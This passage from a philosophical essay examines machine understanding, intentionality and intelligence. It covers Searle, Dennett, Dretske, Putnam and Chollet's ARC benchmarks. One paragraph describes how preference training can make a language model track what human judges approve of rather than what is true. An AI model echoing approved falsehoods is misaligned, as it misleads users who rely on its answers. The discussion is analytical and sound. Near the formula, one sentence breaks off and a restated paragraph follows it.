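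This last step is doubtful. A person can contain a system that does things he can't do himself. Someone who knows nothing about viruses has an immune system that distinguishes one from another. Searle would say that the immune system doesn't literally know anything, and he may be right, but the person's ignorance isn't enough to show it.

Searle had a better answer to the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. His critics' only evidence that the Chinese subsystem understands was its good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough. He also worried that if processing information were enough for understanding, our stomachs would understand things, since we can describe digestion as information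 processing. A defender can reply that stomachs don't answer questions about stories. So Searle shows that the systems reply needs a further argument, but he doesn't show that the system understands nothing.

Bourbaki, in *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, reports a related objection, that no one could follow such huge and complex rules and live long enough to answer a question. According to this objection, a system capable of passing the test would have to rival the brain in richness, and we might miss its understanding if we watched one step at a time, just as we would miss our own if we watched one neuron. This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to the story, but not a reason to think that the system understands.

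The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the world. Searle answered that this concedes his point that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

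Again, this shows what the man doesn't know. If the robot's symbol for "hamburger" regularly occurs when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and the robot then reaches for it, there is some reason to think the symbol is about hamburgers, even though the man can't tell. Searle could insist that a causal connection isn't enough for meaning, and he would be right, since fire causes smoke but smoke doesn't think about fire. Recent work on language models tries to identify what else is needed.

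According to the *other-minds reply*, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. Searle answered that his question was *what* we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks understanding is nothing more than behaving correctly, but it doesn't help someone decide what would count as evidence that an unfamiliar machine understands.

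### Taking back the attribution

Searle came closest to discussing that decision when he considered a robot with a computer in its head that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and whose behaviour nobody can distinguish from a person's. He agreed that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute intentionality to the robot if we knew nothing more about it. But he said we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program explained everything it did. If the program's operator turned out to be a man shuffling symbols he didn't understand, we would think of the robot as an ingenious dummy.

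This could easily be false as a prediction about people. Someone who had lived with such a robot for twenty years might hear about the program and keep treating it the same way. Psychologists could find out how many people would do this, but we still wouldn't know whether those people were mistaken.

Searle evidently meant that they would be. He argued, much as Vannacci does in denying intelligence to language models, that once we have another explanation of the behaviour, we no longer need to suppose there is a mind behind it. His argument faces the same objection, that neuroscience could explain people's behaviour too. Searle could reply, since he held that neurons *cause* mental states and programs don't. However, the Chinese room was supposed to establish that a program can't produce mental states. People who accept that claim will agree that we should withdraw the attribution, but this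 argument gives no new reason to those who doubt it.

The passage does support the more modest conclusion that we should be less sure the robot has a mind once we find a computer in its head. Searle said that we attribute minds to dogs partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours and so presumably have similar causes at work inside. Finding the computer removes the second reason and weakens the first. But this doesn't establish Searle's stronger claim that the only intentionality in the robot belongs to the man. He would also make that claim if the robot had learned its program, so his objection is to how the robot works, not to who made it.

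### Solving problems without understanding them

Searle had no objection to the view he called *weak AI*, that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. This is a view about research methods and doesn't attribute a weaker kind of intelligence to machines. He also accepted that machines can have abilities. His desk adding machine, he wrote, "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he thought a system could have human capacities in some area with no intentionality at all.

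If Searle is right, machines can still solve problems. Suppose GPS controls a mechanical arm that moves real disks. When it finishes, the disks are stacked on the third peg, whether or not any symbol in the program is about disks. Newell and Simon's test of intelligence doesn't require a system to understand the ends it achieves, so a machine could pass it and be intelligent in that sense. Searle would deny their further claim that the machine is doing the same kind of thinking as a person.

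Searle's argument is a stronger objection to the view that intelligence is a quality of the process. If thinking well includes representing things correctly, then a machine whose symbols aren't about anything doesn't think well or badly. We can say that GPS represented disk 3 as being in the wrong place, but on his account only we represent the disk that way.

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. But a simulated adding machine does give correct sums, and a simulated chess player can beat people at chess. Similarly, simulating problem-solving often solves the problem. It may be that a simulation can solve problems but not understand them, which would fit Searle's view.

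Bourbaki reports some critics' argument that scientists call insulin real even when it comes from an artificial source, so we should call a machine's thought real even if it lacks intentionality. The example supports Searle more than his critics, because artificial insulin has the same effects in the body as natural insulin, and Searle always said that a machine with the brain's causal powers could think. For their argument to work, the critics must also assume that solving problems is the effect that matters.

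In later versions of the argument, Searle connected understanding more closely with consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift, and that someone who rejects the connection might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

### Can training give a model meanings of its own?

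*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some states inside language models have meaning that doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation. It starts from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can only go from one string of symbols to another. A language model appears to be stuck in a similar way, going from one list of numbers to another.

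Their solution draws on theories of how brain states come to represent things. Roughly, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state has the *function* of carrying it. A thing's function comes from its history. The heart has the function of pumping blood because doing so helped past hearts persist. Certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so if an optical illusion makes them fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have the function of carrying it, so it can't misrepresent anything.

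Language models get their information about the world from people who wrote about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't see this as a problem, since most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. They find it harder to explain how a state in a model could acquire the function of tracking something outside language when the model's basic task is to predict the next piece of text. They offer two explanations.

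One is that developers also train models on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes such answers more likely, which favours internal states that track the facts. Tracking facts becomes the function of those states because training selected them for doing it. The model can still make mistakes, just as cells in the visual cortex can.

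Coelho Mollo and Millière's other explanation, which they admit is more controversial, is that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough for a model's internal states to represent things. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but the researchers found that its internal states recorded which squares were empty, which were "mine" and which were "yours". When they changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state had come to represent the square because doing so helped the model predict legal moves. Othello has strict rules and few kinds of object, though, and they expect text prediction to produce such representations only in limited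 areas of ordinary language.

Their "intrinsic" meaning differs slightly from Haugeland's original intentionality. They think the sentences people say have intrinsic meaning, whereas for Haugeland those sentences get their meaning from the speakers' thoughts. But both notions exclude meaning that exists only in an onlooker's interpretation, the only kind Searle attributed to computers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are closer to Searle in another respect. They imagine an untrained model that receives, by chance, exactly the same parameters as a trained one. The two models run the same program, but on their account only the trained model's states represent anything, because the other model has no history. They can therefore accept that a program *by itself* has no meaning, while denying that a trained model is only a program. This gives history a role it never had for Searle, and a trained model's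 history supports the claim that its states represent something.

Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), objects to the first explanation because he finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training, which isn't why the models are impressive, should determine whether they have intentionality. Lederman and Mahowald, whose paper compared models to libraries and librarians, similarly object that models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have states that represent things. This answers Grindrod but is a less satisfying reply to Lederman and Mahowald, because it leaves much of what a model writes before this stage without meaning of its own, unless the second explanation covers far more than board games.

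A more serious problem is that judges reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour an answer that agrees with them. The states it selects may then have the function of tracking what judges will approve of. In most cases the approved answer is also the true one, so selection doesn't favour tracking truth over tracking approval. Role-play makes this worse. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, a model that gives sound information when asked to answer as a bird scientist may claim that birds are robots when asked to answer as a conspiracy theorist. It is hard to say whether the second answer is an error or a success. Training on tasks with an independent check, such as whether a program runs, avoids part of the problem because the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

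As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, the argument doesn't show that models understand anything, even if it succeeds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Grindrod's own theory, on which a model's *words* can have intentionality, wouldn't justify attributing mental properties to the model.

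This account of meaning would still bear on problem-solving. If Othello-GPT's states really are about the squares of a board, then the model itself can represent a position correctly or incorrectly, whether or not we interpret it that way. That removes one reason to deny that machines think, although a cell that detects edges also represents something, and nobody calls it intelligent. The account also makes the machine's meanings depend on what its training rewarded. In preference training, people choose the reward, so a critic can ask whether the resulting functions belong to the model or only to those people. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Daniel Dennett gave opposing answers to this question.

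## Whether being designed makes a machine's goals and reasons not its own

Nobody chooses all of their own goals. A child likes sweet food because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit did better than those who didn't, and she learns long division from a teacher. We still say that she wants the cake and that she worked out the sum. A machine gets its goals and much of its method from engineers, and critics often conclude that the goals aren't really the machine's. They need to explain why being engineered counts against a machine when being shaped by evolution and schooling doesn't count against a child.

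Being designed might count against a machine's intelligence or against its autonomy, meaning its capacity to act on goals of its own. Someone can act intelligently without acting on his own goals, as when a general brilliantly plans a retreat that he was ordered to make and thinks foolish. Sceptics often worry about autonomy. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) reports that they are puzzled by the assumption that a mere artifact, however complicated, could ever act of its own accord.

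### Whose thoughts explain the behaviour

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that origin matters to intelligence. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), an address to the American Philosophical Association, he admitted that he couldn't speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium, but he didn't think such gaps made him any less of a thinking being. He thought computers, however, lack something essential.

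Dretske accepted that states inside a machine can be about something. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he granted Searle's point about the Chinese room but thought original intentionality was so common that you could buy some at a hardware store, in the form of a compass. The needle indicates north whether or not anyone reads it. But he thought machines lacked behaviour that happens *because of* what their internal states mean.

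Beckermann's 1989 reply, *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, discusses Dretske's main example, a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, and in that sense means that marijuana is near. The state also causes the wagging, but Dretske denied that its meaning explains the wagging: "it isn't this content that wags the tail". He claimed that when he smelled marijuana himself and wagged a finger to signal it, the meaning did help to produce the movement. He put machines in the same class as the dog.

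Dretske appealed to learning to show how a meaning could produce a movement. The ring of a doorbell means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together. A person who experiences this correlation learns to go to the door when the bell rings. So the correlation that gives the ring its meaning also changes what the ring causes inside her.

Beckermann noticed that this applies to dogs as well. Suppose Hasso's owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen, and Hasso learns to run there when he hears it. By Dretske's own reasoning, the meaning of the bell explains why Hasso runs. But Beckermann doubted that meaning is the cause even here. If the owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains, the ring now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He responds to the meaning he associates with the bell rather than the one it has, and Beckermann thought people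 do the same.

The point about dogs is right, and Dretske came to hold that reasons explain whatever behaviour an organism has learned during its life. He could also answer the point about rain, because in later work he distinguished what triggers a piece of behaviour from what explains why the trigger has that effect. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. The bending starts the boiler rather than some other device because an engineer who knew that the strip bends in the cold wired it that way. What the strip indicates helps to explain the behaviour, but only through the engineer's thoughts. Nobody designed Hasso to run when the bell rings. He came to do so because food had regularly followed the sound, and this remains true after the owner changes the rules.

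Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, applied this idea to intelligence. He thought intelligence could be like money, which nearly everyone has some of, or like wealth, which only people with more than average have. A reader's notes on the paper, in jzhao.xyz's *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, connect the first view with philosophers and the second with computer scientists. Even on the first view, an intelligent system must have thoughts that affect and explain what it does. A thermostat therefore has no intelligence, because the thoughts that explain its behaviour are the engineer's.

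Dretske's test distinguishes between two of the programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi. When disk 3 is in the wrong place, GPS tries to move it because its users put a link between that situation and that move in the table, expecting it to help. The program that learned from a score has its links because they led to high scores, so by Dretske's test it has the better claim to reasons of its own.

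The test doesn't depend on who chose the score. An experimenter who trains a rat with food also decides what to reward, but the rat still has its own reasons for pressing the lever. The rat wanted food before the experiment, though, whereas the program had no goal until somebody gave it a score. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that artificial reinforcement learners can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that plan ahead with a model of their surroundings may even act for reasons.

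But the test is unfair to GPS. The users' thoughts explain why each link is in the table, but not why the program moved disk 1 away from its final peg on the third move, since nobody had considered that move. To explain it, we have to mention the position of the disks and the subgoals the program had set. Dretske's account works best for one link between a signal and a response, and explains much less about a system that combines many links to reach a result its designers hadn't thought of.

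Another difficulty is that a company can train a language model once and then run thousands of copies, most of which have learned nothing themselves. It would be odd if the original had reasons for its answers and an exact copy had none. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises a related doubt by distinguishing between a machine acquiring an internal state and that state coming to represent something. Engineers could install states at the factory that are "destined" to acquire predictable meanings once the machine is at work. If so, Dretske's requirement that a machine interact with the world rules out much less than it seems to.

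### A coin-detector in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Dretske and Searle were wrong to suppose that people differ from machines in this respect. In an essay he first circulated in 1986, he began with the part of an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, this device goes into a state that we can read as "here is a US quarter". It makes mistakes, since certain worthless discs also put it into that state. But the device responds only to an object's weight, size and material, and it does so just as reliably with a disc as with a quarter. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake because the people who built and use the device want quarters.

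Then someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell them apart. Nothing inside the device has changed, and it still goes into the same physical state, but the balboa is now the right coin and the US quarter is the wrong one. Dennett thought that even the meaning of its first acceptance there depends on why the device is in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the device because it could detect balboas, it correctly identifies its first balboa. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may soon notice that the device is useful.

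People who believe in original intentionality can agree with all of this, because they never thought the device's states had any meaning beyond what people give them. Dennett then applied the same rules to people. A man who has seen many horses travels, without knowing it, to a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to another species. When he sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is one of the local animals? Believers in original intentionality say one answer must be correct, however hard it is to discover, but Dennett thought there might be no correct answer.

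### A robot with a sleeper inside

Dennett's other example is about goals. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. Your children can't guard the capsule for that long. You could put it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might decide to build a freeway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

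The robot has to find energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans, because you won't be awake to help. If other people have had the same idea, their robots will compete with yours for fuel, and yours will have to work out when to cooperate. Its ultimate goal is to preserve you, but it will set itself other goals along the way, some of which may take a century. It might even abandon you if another robot persuades it to put a different mission first.

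If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot isn't really planning anything. Dennett argued that the same would then be true of us. He took up the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Like the sleeper, genes can't respond quickly or cleverly to events, and they persist because the bodies they help build do this for them. Those bodies can also develop interests of their own, as when a monk takes a vow of celibacy. If the robot's goals are merely derived because it exists to preserve the sleeper, ours are merely derived too.

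A critic may say that only the robot got its goals from somebody, since the sleeper has a mind and genes don't. Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thought it could favour a feature for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for their sound. He concluded that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and that our intentionality derives from it just as a robot's derives from ours.

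Dennett liked this result because the chain ends in natural selection, which doesn't think. Dretske had complained, in a passage quoted in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes, that a recipe for thought can't include other people's interpretations, because that would be like making candy out of candy. Dennett's chain avoids this problem because natural selection doesn't interpret anything.

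"Derived" has two meanings in this argument. The words in an encyclopedia have derived meaning because they would mean something else if we used them differently. Our goals derive from natural selection because it led us to have them, but it can't change what they are by interpreting them differently. So someone can accept Dennett's account of where our goals came from and still hold that our thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

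But this reply also supports the view that the robot's goals are its own. By 2200, the sleeper is unconscious and everybody who knew the plan is dead. Nobody is interpreting the robot's states, but it keeps looking for fuel. Its situation is more like ours than like the encyclopedia's. Dennett's example is therefore a good reason to reject the inference from "someone made it for a purpose" to "its goals aren't its own", even if he was wrong that there may be no fact about what people mean.

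Dretske told Dennett in a letter that people could create an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. On this view, the robot might acquire it by learning during its first years of service. So the two men disagreed more about the new robot than about the experienced one.

Dennett had two objections to giving learning this special role. He took one from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked when the learning period ends. Dretske needed an answer because, on his account, a state can be mistaken only after learning has fixed what it means, and nothing marks that point. The other objection was about instinct, such as a newly hatched cuckoo rolling the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything. Dennett asked why trial and error over many generations can't give a state its meaning if trial and error during one life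 can.

Dretske accepted that he had to deny beliefs to the cuckoo. He had some reason to treat the two processes differently, because selection explains who is in a group better than it explains why a member is as she is. If a choir admits only people who can sing, the auditions explain why everyone in it can sing. They don't explain why Anna can, but her singing lessons may. Training changes a neural network as lessons change Anna, so this distinction tends to favour trained machines over both thermostats and cuckoos. It is a much finer distinction than the one between designed and natural things. (The two men were still arguing when Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replied to his critics. He called the section on Dretske "Dretske's Blind Spot".)

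### Playing back a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had looked at similar objections more than twenty years earlier. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as a person but has quite different parts. He asked whether Oscar could be conscious, though two of the arguments he considered would also count against Oscar's intelligence.

One objection was that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a phonograph record plays music, so that when we laugh at its joke we are appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam agreed that this would be true of a robot whose brain was a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. But such a robot couldn't learn anything the programmer didn't know, so it wouldn't have a human psychology. He asked readers to imagine instead a robot that starts out as helpless as a baby and grows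 up among people. If it eventually makes up a joke, the programmer invented a system capable of producing a joke, not the joke itself. Turing had said much the same about teachers and pupils, and Block later said it about programmers.

The other argument was that a robot has no real character, because someone could reprogram it at any time to do the reverse of what it did before. The philosopher Kurt Baier had applied a version of this argument to feelings. If a robot acts pleased when a certain part of it jangles, he said, somebody could reprogram it to act as if the jangling hurt, so the jangling can't be pleasant in itself. Putnam replied that if the pleasure corresponds to some peripheral event, a surgeon could presumably rewire a person in the same way. But if it corresponds to a highly organised state of the whole brain, such a simple reversal may be impossible in a robot too.

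Putnam also considered an operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen. He argued that the surgeon hasn't created a monster if the patient can still learn and change, and perhaps go back to crime. He said that since Oscar has a human psychology, people can reprogram Oscar just as far as they can reprogram a human. That is true, but only because of how he defined Oscar. Engineers can replace an existing machine's goals in seconds and test the result a thousand times, and no surgeon can do anything like that to a person.

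Putnam's more general reply applies whatever Oscar's psychology is. Both arguments rely on the robot's being an artifact whose maker selected its behaviour in advance, and we just happen not to be artifacts of that kind. If we found out tomorrow that superior beings had made us and anticipated everything we would say, these arguments would require us to conclude that we had never been conscious. We would also have to conclude that we had never been intelligent, which is hard to believe because people have already proved theorems. Putnam also imagined robots that build other robots, and a robot philosopher who would eventually argue that the robots they built were mere machines, while he was a real person.

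*Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (National Humanities Center, 2011) sets a more reasonable requirement. It says we think of C3PO in *Star Wars* as smart because he acts appropriately to his goals, such as helping the rebels and protecting Luke, in situations that nobody could have anticipated. It adds that whatever enables a robot to do this must be entirely "on board". That excludes a robot that someone steers by radio, but not one whose designer finished working on it years ago.

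### A man with no past

If goals and thoughts are one's own because of their history, removing that history should make a difference. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This *Swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything wrong.

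Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because it had never met them. He also couldn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts, because it hadn't learned the words in circumstances that would give them meaning. Dretske accepted such conclusions. He imagined lightning in a junkyard creating a duplicate of his old car. If the needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't move, he said, the gauge isn't broken, because it was never supposed to do anything.

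This is easier to believe about the meaning of words than about intelligence. If Swampman were given the Tower of Hanoi on the day he came into existence, he would reason about which disk is in the way, or at least do whatever Davidson's brain did when Davidson reasoned about it. Someone who judges intelligence by results would count this as intelligent, and so would someone who judges it by the process, unless they also require the process to have a history. Block, who thought his conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, would presumably say that Swampman was as intelligent as Davidson.

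Swampman is also a problem for anyone who thinks a machine's goals aren't its own because they came from somebody else. Nobody gave Swampman his wish to go home, so if having no designer were all that mattered, his goals would be more his own than anyone's. But on Davidson's view, he has no goals yet. A critic who relies on history therefore has to say what the right history contains besides the absence of a designer.

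### Foresight, resetting and survival

One suggested difference is that a designer, unlike evolution, has foresight. Foresight matters to intelligence when the designer has already worked out the answers, as the programmers of Block's machine had, because the machine then has little left to do. But a designer who foresees only that the robot will need fuel still leaves the robot to find it, so that foresight matters at most to the robot's autonomy.

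The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who can predict everything. She assembles a human embryo atom by atom so that thirty years later the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular act. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie acts freely, but anything clever he does is just as clever as it would be if he had been conceived in the usual way.

The designer's ability to reset the machine's goals may matter more, but it has hardly anything to do with intelligence. If Samuel had reversed one sign, his checkers program could have learned to lose as efficiently as it learned to win. Frequent resetting would ruin a long project, but so would a manager who kept changing his mind, and that failure wouldn't show that the employees lacked intelligence.

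Resetting does bear on autonomy. If someone can replace my goals whenever those goals become inconvenient, I keep them only with that person's permission. But the threat comes from the control someone has now, whoever made the machine. The sleeper made the robot but can't reset it until 2401. If an implant let somebody else alter a person's desires, she would lose much of her autonomy, even though she is a product of evolution and grew up like everyone else.

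The most serious suggestion is that goals must arise from a system's efforts to stay in existence. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends the strong thesis that only living creatures, and not machines such as sophisticated robots, literally have psychological states. In the 1950s, the philosopher Hans Jonas objected to cybernetics on the grounds that *serving* a purpose is different from *having* one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it but has nothing to gain by hitting the ship, whereas a living cell has something to gain or lose because it must keep rebuilding itself or die, as Jaeger and his colleagues also argued about organisms. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, similarly held that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they have some relevance to whatever is manipulating them.

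This is a real difference between a cell and a chess program. It isn't obvious which side Dennett's robot is on. The robot must find energy to keep working, but a defender of the self-maintenance view can point out that a robot with a flat battery stays intact and will run again once recharged, whereas a starved cell falls apart. The defender can add that the robot's survival matters for the sleeper's sake. If engineers built a machine that had to keep replacing its own materials to stay in one piece, then on the self-maintenance view it could have goals of its own even though people designed it. So on this view nearly all present machines lack goals of their own, but not because they were designed.

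Self-maintenance also doesn't explain most human goals very well. People spend years on chess problems, and some die for a cause. A defender can reply that only a creature with a stake in its own survival could come to care about such things. Caring may have begun that way, but showing that it couldn't begin any other way requires a further argument.

Having a stake in survival seems neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. Bacteria have such a stake but are not good at solving problems outside a narrow range, and a chess program can beat its human opponents without one. The self-maintenance view counts against the program's intelligence only if thinking requires meanings that matter to the thinker. Searle's objection to judging intelligence by results depended on the same disputed claim. The self-maintenance view counts much more directly against the idea that the program *wants*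 to win.

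## Measuring intelligence after subtracting what the developers built in

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet (2019) argued that we can learn little about a chess program's intelligence from its wins against people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer that she learned it, using abilities that would have let her learn many other things. We can't infer this about a program if its designers programmed the skill into it.

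Chollet thought developers could give a system as much skill as they liked at a task they knew about in advance, either by building in knowledge or by having it practice. If an engineer works out the solution to an IQ-test question and writes it as a program, the only intelligence at work is hers. OpenAI Five got its skill at the video game Dota 2 from practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, though it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

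Subtracting what the developers built in gives critics a reason to stop saying that a task requires intelligence once a machine has mastered it. Turing had attributed that reaction to the observer's state of mind. Chollet thought the critics were right to distinguish the intelligence that went into making a chess program from the finished program. In a person, the learner and the finished skill always come together, so we rarely need to distinguish them. But Newell and Simon could object that a finished program may still have to choose wisely in a position nobody has seen before.

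### Situations that nobody foresaw

If developers can build in skill at a familiar task, a test of intelligence has to use unfamiliar ones. Chollet distinguished two kinds of unfamiliarity. In *system-centric generalization*, the situation is new to the system. For example, a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs may correctly label a photograph it has never processed, although its developers prepared it for photographs of that sort. In *developer-aware generalization*, the situation is new to the system's developers as well. The second definition follows from the first if we treat the developers as part of the system.

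Block's Aunt Bertha machine can handle conversations that are new to it, but none that are new to its programmers, because they wrote every conversation in advance. GPS does a little better on the Tower of Hanoi, though its users knew the puzzle and had written hints for it. Chollet was more interested in machines that could handle a wide range of situations their makers hadn't planned for, such as a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee.

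### The formula

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Without most of its subscripts, his formula is

"On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its training. The formula is I = Avg [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E)], averaged over every task in the scope and summed over every curriculum C, the sequence of training the system receives. GD is how much the task requires the system to generalize beyond its training, P is the system's built-in knowledge of the task, and E is the relevant information it gains from training. P(C) is the probability of the curriculum, θ is the skill level the system must reach, and ω is the value placed on reaching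 it. If the other terms are equal, a system with more built-in knowledge of a task gets a lower score.

The *scope* is the set of tasks we care about. Chollet chose tasks that people can do, because he thought human intelligence was specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all agents on one absolute scale.

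For each task, θ is the required skill level and ω is a weight for how much we value reaching it. A curriculum is a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and P(C) is the probability of curriculum C.

The other three terms are all shares of the shortest program that could do the task at the required level. *Priors* (P) are the share that the system's starting state already supplies. *Experience* (E) is the share that the system gets from relevant new information during training. *Generalization difficulty* (GD) is the share that would still be missing if we had only the starting state and the simplest program that handles all the training cases. It is high when the test differs a lot from the training cases.

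Suppose two teams build systems for a maze game, and both systems clear 90% of the levels in a final test. One team wrote in many rules, such as "guards can't see through walls", and the other wrote in very few. With one task, one curriculum, and ω and θ set to 1 for simplicity, the scores might be as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with many hand-written rules | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
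| System with few | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The second system scores six times as high as the first, even though it needed three times as much experience. The first system's hand-written rules lower its score in two ways, by increasing its priors and by leaving it less to work out when the test levels differ from the training levels.

Chollet wanted to subtract the developers' contribution, but his formula depends on what the starting state contains, not on who put it there. It would subtract an inherited instinct in the same way, so it doesn't count being designed as a defect.

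### Puzzles without a stated rule

Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, every area enclosed by a green line might turn yellow. Another might involve counting shapes or continuing a pattern. The solver has to notice which features matter, a step that Dreyfus said people usually do for machines.

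The tasks avoid words and cultural symbols. They assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, a few expectations that people may be born with. For example, people expect that objects persist when they look away, that some things move in pursuit of goals, and that small collections can be counted. Developers can practise on public tasks, but the official scores come from tasks they haven't seen.

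Even so, people found ways to supply part of the method. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released a harder version of the puzzles in 2025. It suspects that developers of leading models have since improved their models' skill at both versions through practice, perhaps without meaning to. A model can generate thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers, and train on the reasoning that worked.

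The foundation gives models the grids as numbers, and its prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

### Games without instructions

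ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves. The first level is easy enough to learn the basics by trying things, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications.

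These games leave out much of the problem specification. Unlike GPS, a player has to discover both what the moves do and what counts as success. But the game designer, not the player, chose the goal and wrote the test for it, and reaching the next level shows the player that it has passed.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Squaring the ratio means that blind trial and error scores close to zero. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't lower the score.

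The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. An ordinary player would therefore not score 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The best model around the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave a best score of 0.37% in March, under an earlier scoring rule. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another on games the foundation keeps private, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than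 the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### The model or the software around it

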